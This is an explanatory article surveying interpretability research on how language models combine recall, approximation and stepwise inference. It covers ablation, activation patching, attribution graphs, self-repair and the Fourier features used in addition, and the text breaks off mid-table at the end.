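# How language models combine logic, recall and approximation to produce an answer

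## What counts as a separate route to an answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. It then answers questions by predicting the next word or piece of a word, adding it to the text, and repeating. Training rewards good predictions but doesn't specify how the network should arrive at them. A network could give the same answer, 15, to "What is 7 + 8?" by recalling a stored sum, by following a procedure for adding, or by estimating the size of the result and using some trick to find the last digit.

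Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, and it has repeatedly found that a model often combines several methods, such as logic, recall and approximation, to produce an answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical survey of the field, describes the result as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. It compares a model's output to the verdict of a gigantic committee whose members vary drastically in expertise and work mostly in isolation. "Several mechanisms" can mean different things, though, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these networks work.

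### From text to a score for every token

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about money or rivers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, from 2020), and each layer has two parts.

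The attention part consists of many attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. At the token "bank", a head computes a match score for each earlier token and copies in information from those that score highly, such as "water" and "mud". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It combines the information that attention has gathered there and adds associated information stored in its weights during training. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together activate a single unit, whose outgoing connections then add "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". Real networks spread such features over many neurons, and their attention heads also store some facts.

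Parallel routes are possible because attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector they read instead of replacing it, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's total by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from the likely candidates. One complete run from text to scores is called a forward pass.

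Write $x_0$ for the original token vector, $o_1, \dots, o_n$ for the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at the last position, and $u_t$ for the row of the final matrix that belongs to candidate token $t$. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the total, the logit is

$$\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot x_0 + u_t \cdot o_1 + \dots + u_t \cdot o_n$$

So each component contributes its own amount for or against each candidate, and the contributions add up.

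Beckmann and Queloz describe a case from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 (2024) that shows why this matters. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words like "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, including football, while the name raises the score of basketball in particular. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sport words add 3 to the logits of "basketball" and "football", and that the name adds 3 to those of "basketball" and "Chicago". Softmax makes a token's probability proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. If these are the only three candidates and their logits start at 0, each path alone leaves "basketball" tied with another token at about 49% each. Together, the paths give "basketball" a logit of 6 and the other two tokens 3 each, which raises the probability of "basketball" to about 91%.

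Elhage and colleagues wrote models out as sums of separate end-to-end paths, but the models were very simple, with at most two attention layers, no MLPs and no normalisation. In the one-layer model, one path ran straight from the current token to the output and captured pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama"; every other path ran through one head. In models with more than one layer, later layers use the output of earlier ones, so one contribution can depend on another. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons delete information that other layers had stored. The architecture allows several computations to affect one token, but experiments are needed to show whether they do and how independent they are.

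### Recall, approximation and stepwise inference

A route is a causal path from question to answer that has its own kind of intermediate content and its own effect on the answer. Three kinds of route come up repeatedly.

The question "What is the capital of Japan?" calls for recall, because nobody can work out "Tokyo" from the meaning of the question. Recall means producing an answer from an association stored in training, without deriving it.

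Approximation means computing a range or rough magnitude for the answer. If someone asks roughly what a £48 coat and a £53 pair of shoes cost together, "about £100" is a good reply, and a person can give it without knowing that the last digit is 1. Approximation can also contribute to an exact answer, as when a model adding 36 and 59 computes the sum's rough size alongside its last digit.

The question "Today is Tuesday; what day will it be in ten days?" calls for stepwise inference, which means computing an intermediate result and using it to compute the next. Seven of the ten days lead back to Tuesday, and the remaining three lead to Friday. The three is an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, distinguishes an implicit form, which takes place in the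 network's activations, from an explicit form, in which the model writes its steps out as a chain of thought. A model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas without mentioning Texas may be reasoning implicitly. Within a forward pass, a step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the model can take. When the model writes a step out, that step becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, which can start again from the bottom layer.

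These labels can be hard to apply because one kind of route can contain steps of another. Children learn to add 47 + 38 by adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. Most people remember 7 + 8 from a table of one-digit sums, so recall supplies some of the steps. The calculation as a whole is still stepwise inference, because the tens digit depends on an intermediate result, the carried 1. A person who had memorised "47 + 38 = 85" would be using recall for the whole calculation. Finding a stored fact in a computation is therefore not enough to classify the route, which also depends on what the network does with the fact afterwards.

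### Three tests for separateness

Three tests help determine whether two computations are separate routes to an answer or parts of the same route. They are whether the computations carry different intermediate content, whether changing either one affects the answer while the other stays fixed, and whether they make different characteristic errors.

A small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023, discussed at length by Beckmann and Queloz, passes all three. It learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. The network first memorised its training examples, then developed a general procedure, and for part of its training it contained both methods. The methods differed in content, since the first stored individual sums and the second computed positions on a circle. The researchers could disable either one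 and measure what the other achieved alone. The errors also differed, because memorisation didn't help with sums missing from the training data.

Large models are rarely this easy to analyze, and each test has limitations. The test for intermediate content can find only what researchers have thought to look for. Finding that content doesn't show that the model uses it, since a network can hold information that doesn't affect the answer. The test would also count two copies of the same procedure in different heads as one route, even if either copy could produce the answer alone.

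Varying one computation while holding the other fixed gives better evidence of cause and effect. It also distinguishes parallel routes from successive steps. If "Dallas" affects the answer only through "Texas", then holding the internal representation of Texas fixed removes Dallas's influence, and the two belong to one chain. But the results can be hard to interpret. If either of two routes is strong enough to produce the answer by itself, disturbing one may leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher who looks only at the answer and ignores the logits will conclude that the disturbance had no effect. If one computation switches another on or off, its measured effect depends on the value at which the experimenter held the other fixed.

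Errors can help distinguish routes without access to the network's internals. Faulty recall tends to produce an associated item, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. Approximation produces near misses. Someone who adds 47 and 38 and forgets the carry gets 75, exactly ten too low. But this test doesn't work on a model that answers every question correctly, and one procedure can fail in several ways. Forgetting a carry and misremembering 7 + 8, for example, are different errors in the same calculation. Agreement among the tests is therefore much stronger evidence than any one result.

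### Four meanings of "several methods"

The claim that a model uses several methods can mean at least four things. In the Michael Jordan example, two paths contribute to one token in one forward pass, which makes them parallel routes in the strict sense.

A model can also answer similar questions by different routes. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for this in three small open models. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. For each variant they identified a circuit, the subset of components and connections that appears to carry out the task. Then they measured how well that circuit alone reproduced the whole model's behaviour on another variant, on a scale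 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions. In a task where the model had to report which object was in which box, a circuit from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 when the question concerned the first object in the list and 0.27 when it concerned the eighth. In another 86 pairs, the transfer worked in only one direction, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other rather than that the two are separate. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence for different mechanisms, and none of them involved arithmetic.

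Of the four situations, only parallel routes and routes that vary with the input concern how a network combines logic, recall and approximation.

Voting combines answers outside the network. A developer can run a model many times on the same question and keep the most common answer. The written solutions differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Ten solutions may all depend on the same internal route, and any one of them may use several.

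The other is a chain of thought that reads like a conversation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers used another language model to judge the reasoning on 8,262 problems. It identified far more questioning, disagreement and changes of perspective than in the reasoning of ordinary chat models. It also divided the text among distinct voices, such as a proposer of ideas and a sceptical checker. The conversational style seems to affect accuracy. When the researchers amplified an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, like "Oh!", in a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, the share of arithmetic puzzles it solved rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

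That experiment reaches inside the network, but the voices are stretches of text that the judge identified by reading. Kim and colleagues checked the judge on transcripts of human debates, where it assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. A model's reasoning has no real speakers to check the judge's labels against. The same network produces every voice, and a passage with five voices could come from one internal route or from many. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether such text is a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining a discussion.

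### Algorithms and components

Even within a single forward pass, knowing where a computation happens is different from knowing what it is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) places mechanistic interpretability at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. An explanation at this level describes how information flows through the network and which operations transform it, and it supports predictions about what would change if an input or a component were different. A list of components, such as two heads in layer 12 and the MLP in layer 15, only gives the computation's location.

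For the modular addition network there is an algorithm to state. The network represents each number $n$ as an angle, $2\pi k n/113$, where $k$ is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs using the school formula

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and its counterpart for the sine, which give the position of $a+b$ on the circle. Each candidate answer $c$ then receives a score that follows the cosine of the angle for $a+b-c$. That score is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. This description explains why the network succeeds on sums it never saw in training, which no list of its components could do.

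Counting components is a poor way to count routes. One attention head can perform several operations at once, so two routes may share it. An accurate list of components can also include two mechanisms without showing that they are separate. Rai and colleagues showed this with a dataset that was half arithmetic and half questions about objects in boxes. They extracted one circuit for the whole dataset from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits extracted for each task separately scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. By the usual measure, the combined circuit looked like a good explanation of a single mechanism, although nearly all its connections came from one or the other of two quite different mechanisms.

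Identifying the algorithm doesn't always settle how many routes there are either. The modular addition network runs the same procedure on five circles in parallel, each with a different value of $k$. A slow-turning circle scores 12 and 14 almost as highly as the correct answer, 13. A faster one separates 13 from its neighbours better but also gives high scores to wrong answers further away. Only the sum over all five circles reliably identifies 13. The circles could count as five routes because each has its own effect and errors, or as one because they all carry the same kind of content and follow the same formula. Beckmann and Queloz describe them both as a single algorithm and as an early glimpse of many mechanisms working in parallel.

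## How researchers find and test internal routes

The modular addition network was easy to take apart because it is small and does only one thing. A language model is much harder because the numbers it computes have no labels. Nothing marks one of them as a carried digit or as the state that contains Dallas. But researchers can read every number, overwrite any of them in the middle of a forward pass, and rerun the same prompt as often as they like. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that most people who study causes in the real world can't do this so freely.

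Methods for studying a language model's internal values support different claims. Some show only that the values contain certain information, while others show that a component affects the answer. The strictest methods test whether a proposed algorithm predicts how the network will respond when researchers change those values.

### Reading information out of the network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations at one layer. If a probe can use layer 10 to predict whether an addition problem needs a carry, even for problems it wasn't trained on, then layer 10 contains enough information to determine this. But the model may not use that information, and the probe itself, if powerful, may be computing the carry from the digits.

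The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It takes the residual stream partway through the network, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the final matrix to get a score for every token. Researchers can also apply it to one component's output to get that component's own term in the sum that makes up a logit. This term is the component's direct effect, meaning the effect it has on the logit directly, not through any later component.

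Readings from early layers are less reliable because their output is suited to the layers after them rather than to the final matrix. Later layers may also undo an earlier layer's output. McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that regularly lower the score of the leading token, so a component can have a large direct effect but make much less difference to the answer.

### Removing one route, then two

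Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing its contribution. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (the choice can change the result). They then run the rest of the forward pass and measure how much the answer's logit changes. This change is the total effect, which includes the effects of any resulting changes in later components.

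Removing one component at a time can't show how two routes combine. Suppose that routes A and B both favour the right answer, and that with both intact it leads its closest competitor by 4 logits. Here is the lead that remains under three possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The routes add | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
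| Both are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose routes A and B together produce an answer's 4-logit lead. If their contributions add, removing one route at a time measures each correctly, with A contributing 3 logits and B contributing 1. If either route is enough to produce the full lead, removing just one doesn't change it, and a researcher who ran only these tests would wrongly conclude that neither route matters. If both routes are needed, removing either one eliminates the whole lead, so the two appear to contribute 8 logits in total.

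Only the double removal exposes the mistake. Take the loss from removing both and subtract the two single losses:

$$I = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

This gives $4-3-1=0$ for routes that add, $4-0-0=4$ when either is enough, and $4-4-4=-4$ when both are needed.

The bottom row is also ambiguous. The answer may need two separate routes, A and B, or a single chain in which A feeds B. Both would produce the same numbers, since breaking either link breaks the chain. To distinguish them, researchers can remove A while holding B at its normal value, as with Dallas and Texas. The lead then stays at 4 in a chain, but falls to 0 if the answer needs two separate routes.

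All three patterns seem to occur in real models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call them ADDER, OR and AND gates. They sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, into the three types, using the task in which John gives an apple to Mary. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but very little for OR gates. The OR gates almost always joined connections with the same function, which suggests spare copies, while AND gates tended to join connections with different functions. The number of each type they found depended heavily on the search method, so the counts don't show which arrangement is most common.

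*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a stranger example from the same model and task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and earlier researchers had identified 26 of them as the circuit. Ablating those 26 lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the 26 alone. The other 118 heads therefore increase the right name's lead when the circuit is intact but reduce it when the circuit is ablated.

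Testing heads in combination can reveal effects that single-head tests miss, but 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, and some effects need larger groups. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 50 sets of two or more heads. The researchers found each set by searching for a group whose removal would push the model's output into a chosen category. Removing any single head from these sets by itself did not produce the chosen category.

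### Self-repair

Backup components can produce the result in the table's middle row. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them while studying the GPT-2 small circuit. In the circuit's last stage, several "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers removed all of these heads at once and were surprised that the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the eight most influential are called backup name mover heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too much on any one part.

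A year later McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and used the logit lens to compare every later layer's contribution before and after. On one prompt, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits, so removing a layer that directly contributed 10 logits would reduce the final logit by only about 3.

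An attention layer that takes over another's job is a second route to the answer, or at least a spare one. An MLP that only pushes less against the answer is not a second route, because it never supported the answer. Suppose one component adds 3 logits to the answer's lead and a later one, responding to it, subtracts 1. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the lead drops by 2 instead of 3. The smaller drop looks like repair even though no other component has taken over the work.

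Rushing and Nanda later attributed self-repair partly to late neurons of this kind and partly to normalisation, and they doubted that it had a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have a single mechanism. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They turned that signal down by degrees instead of deleting it. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal had its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at $-1$ it had the value for the opposite statement.

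A backup that switches on when the main signal fails should do nothing at first and then jump. What Ahmad and colleagues saw was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict, $\text{own}_r$ is the part of that contribution that doesn't depend on the main signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A negative slope means the unit counteracts the signal, including in the intact model. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two settings in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

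This is good evidence that some apparent repair is only a weakening of suppression. It comes from one task, though, and from units that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their weights favoured or suppressed words like "true" and "lie". Other results suggest that backups exist too. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a small open model. Backup heads contributed more, while suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backups didn't trigger the backups, so their response must depend on something else as well.

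Vaidyanathan and colleagues also re-examined the original backup heads in GPT-2 small. One of them does act as a backup, since ablating it causes a drop of 0.05 logits normally and 0.31 once the name movers have been removed. But three of the four that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. These three are better described as ordinary contributors that the first search overlooked.

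### Swapping values between prompts

Ablation can show that a component matters, but not why. Activation patching can help show why by using two prompts that differ in a known way. Researchers run the model on both, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If the prompts differ only in who gives the apple, and copying one head's output changes the name the model predicts, that output carries information that depends on who gives the apple.

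There are two ways to do this. Noising copies a value from the altered prompt into the original run to see whether the result gets worse. Denoising copies a value from the original run into the altered one to see whether the result recovers. In the table, noising starts from the left-hand column and denoising from the right-hand one. When either route is enough, noising one of them doesn't change the lead, but restoring one raises it from 0 to 4. When both are needed, noising either one eliminates the lead, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Chen and colleagues note that most automated searches for circuits use noising, which makes them poor at finding alternative routes.

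Denoising and noising can give very different estimates of the same head's effect. For one name mover head in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 2.58 logits by denoising and 0.29 by noising. When they ranked all of the model's heads by each method, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.51. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15.

The results depend heavily on the second prompt. When the prompts were identical except that the two names were swapped, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. But this comparison obscures the heads in the circuit that detect a repeated name, because a name repeats in both prompts. Those heads show up clearly only when the second prompt has no repeated name.

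Patching a head's whole output also doesn't show which later component uses it. To find out, researchers use path patching, which changes only what one chosen component receives from that head.

### Testing a stated algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether changing the network's activations affects its answers as the algorithm predicts. Suppose the proposal is that a model adds two-digit numbers column by column, and that certain directions in the activations at layer 15 hold the carried digit. Adding 47 and 38 requires a carry, and adding 41 and 32 doesn't. If the proposal is right, copying the activation values along those directions from the first run into the second should change the second answer from 73 to 83. Researchers repeat this swap, called an interchange intervention, for many pairs of problems and count how often the answer matches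 the prediction.

This is a demanding test, because a wrong algorithm or a wrong location should soon produce wrong predictions. Ahmad and colleagues used a numerical version, fitting their lines at three settings and checking them at others. But two algorithms can predict the same result for every swap researchers have tried. For example, if those directions in layer 15 held a rough estimate of the sum instead of a carried digit, copying them could also raise the answer by ten. Copying only part of an activation might also activate a path that the model doesn't normally use, though researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice. Researchers can also test only the algorithms they have thought of.

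### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to find candidate mechanisms without guessing them in advance. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced which others as the model produced its output for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

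Single neurons are poor units for such a diagram because most respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

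The imitation often differs from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer research model, and their best imitation of it chose the same next token as the original on only half of a test set that left out the easiest predictions. To make the outputs match exactly on a particular prompt, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the imitation got wrong. The graph can't explain these corrections, because error nodes influence later features but have no inputs of their own.

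Next, they freeze the attention patterns. They record how strongly each head attended to each position in the original run and treat those values as fixed, along with the scaling factors used in normalisation. This turns the input to each feature $t$ into a simple sum over earlier nodes $s$:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the earlier node is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Each term is one arrow in the graph.

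Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand. They can combine three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts into one box if all that matters is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method that handled every case, so the simplified diagrams in their papers depend on human judgement.

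The graph describes the imitation, so researchers still have to check it against the original model. They suppress or boost a group of features in the original and see whether the results match the arrows. The Michael Jordan example comes from such an experiment, which Ameisen and colleagues ran on the 18-layer model, not Claude. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features strongly affected the score of "basketball" but affected the other group much less, as expected if the two are parallel routes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

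### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They call the examples "existence proofs", which can show that a model used two routes on a certain prompt, but not how often it does so.

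Freezing attention causes some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Using the graph, they could trace the answer "B" back to a feature on the correct option, but not how the model had picked that option, because the choice happened in the attention patterns. In another case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

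The graphs show only active features, so they miss mechanisms that work by keeping a feature off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises the name in a question. To explain why the model answers such a question, a researcher has to know about these features already and add them to the graph by hand.

Features can also be too specific, which is a particular problem when counting routes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. One mechanism could therefore look like several across different prompts.

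The validation experiments also have weaknesses. One layer after an intervention, the imitation and the original respond similarly (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but their responses diverge quickly over later layers. Researchers usually altered whole groups of features and reported the layer where the effect was largest. Their technique also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's final answer, such as the switch to Sacramento.

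*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, independently tests circuit tracing on GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a later year, and earlier researchers had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the start date and lower the rest. Goodfire trained a transcoder that matched the model's next token 59% of the time. The transcoder found relevant features, which respond to larger numbers, but it did not reproduce the mechanism described in the earlier study. The most influential feature favoured high years almost regardless of the start date, and would promote 62 even after a start year of 90.

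### Which models researchers have examined

GPT-2 small is still the standard test case seven years after its release because its apple-giving circuit is the closest thing the field has to a known answer. Most other experiments use open models that researchers can run themselves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested larger versions of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and Ahmad and colleagues used four models from 2024.

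The most capable model in these studies is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. It is two years older than the newest models in use in late 2026, and it was not built to be the strongest of its own generation. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on a closed model, and training a transcoder is expensive even for a developer. Some researchers have also moved away from this work, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more immediate uses.

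Researchers therefore mostly don't know whether newer models use the same routes. But Ameisen and colleagues compared their 18-layer model with Claude 3.5 Haiku on two-digit addition and found the same structure in both, with clearer patterns in Haiku.

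## Rough size and exact digits in mental addition

One way to add 36 and 59 without pen and paper is to notice that the total is somewhere in the nineties and that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Only 95 fits both, and there's no need to carry anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in roughly this way. In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025 for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path estimates the size of the sum while another finds its last digit. (When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, which neither path does.)

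### Tracing 36 + 59

To see what each feature in the graph responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign. An operand plot shows the results on a square grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature for sums near 92 produces a diagonal band, since 12 + 80, 36 + 56 and 60 + 32 all lie on the same diagonal. A feature for second numbers ending in 9 produces ten parallel stripes. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, in either order, produces 200 separate dots. The plot shows every case in which the feature is active on these prompts, so a label like "the sum is near 92" depends much less on a researcher's judgement than a label like "Texas".

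The size path begins with features that respond to the rough size of each number, including one for adding something near 57. These features activate one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. These labels are approximate, so 36 and 60 need not add up to 92. The digit path begins with features for numbers that end in 6 or 9. These features activate one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Both paths then raise the score of 95. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision, which this simplified description omits.

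Lindsey and colleagues call the middle feature on each path a lookup table feature. The one for 6 and 9 stores the result of adding those digits, so this step of the digit path is recall.

A limit on what a single feature can detect explains why the model needs this step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5, and let $f(a)$ and $g(b)$ be the amounts that the first and second digits contribute to its total. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. That is impossible, because

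$$[f(1)+g(4)]+[f(2)+g(3)]=[f(1)+g(3)]+[f(2)+g(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too. The model therefore needs some features that detect particular combinations, and later features that collect all the combinations with the same result.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. The observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the correct answer was 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, the year the model predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for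 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit became that of 9 + 9, while the decade and century stayed the same.

Suppressing the lookup feature in the citation had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of the feature's influence came through the later features for the sum, as expected if the lookup is an intermediate step. Lookup features can also contribute to longer calculations. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but with the multiplication sign present, they also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27.

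Interventions on 36 + 59 suggest that the two paths are largely separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 shut down the digit path but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the size features weakened the size path but not the digit path. With the final 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, which combines the correct tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. This explanation is incomplete, because the same reasoning predicts 92 when the final 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91.

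### How a rough size and a last digit determine the sum

Suppose the size path puts the sum within 4 of 92, so between 88 and 96. Only one number in that range, 95, ends in 5. An estimate within 4 is enough for any sum, because nine consecutive whole numbers all have different last digits.

If the estimate is only accurate to within 10, its range is 82 to 102, which includes both 85 and 95. The digit path supports both equally because they end in 5, so a wrong choice gives an answer that is off by exactly ten. In column addition, the carried 1 determines the choice by raising the sum of the tens digits from 8 to 9. A precise enough estimate makes the carry unnecessary. If the digit path fails instead, the answer should be close to 95 but have the wrong last digit.

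The model doesn't need to represent a range explicitly, because adding logits can have the same effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the size path gives each candidate 8 logits minus its distance from 92, and the digit path gives 6 logits to every number ending in 5:

| Candidate | Size path | Digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 94 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 95 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
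| 96 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The size path alone scores 94 higher than 95, and the digit path alone doesn't distinguish 95 from 85. Adding the two scores puts 95 four logits ahead of the next candidate, which gives it about 97% of the probability among these four. The candidate with the highest size score, 92, gets a total of only 8.

If the estimate drops from 92 to 89, the size path adds 4 logits to 85 and only 2 to 95. The digit path adds 6 to each, so 85 wins by 10 to 8, and a drop of three in the estimate makes the answer wrong by ten.

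### Slow waves for size, fast waves for digits

A year before the Claude study, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024) found a similar division in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. They then used the logit lens to track how its answers developed from layer to layer. Between layers 20 and 30 (of 48), the leading answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one.

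Zhou and colleagues also examined what each attention layer and MLP added to the logit of every number from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the one in layer 45 raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, like the correct answer, 108. Most MLPs also raised the logits of numbers close to 108.

Patterns like these are easier to separate with Fourier analysis, which rewrites any pattern as a sum of waves. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers can raise the logits of all the even numbers and lower those of the odd ones. One that repeats every 10 can peak at 8, 18, 28 and so on, including 108. These fast, or high-frequency, waves carry information about remainders. A slow wave that repeats every 520 numbers has one broad peak, which can favour numbers near 108 but can't distinguish 108 from 107. In GPT-2-XL, the strongest fast waves repeated about every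 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to single out 108.

To find out whether the model depends on these waves, the researchers filtered out either the slow or the fast ones, drawing the line at a repeat of about 10 numbers. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to the following levels:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
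|---|---|---|---|
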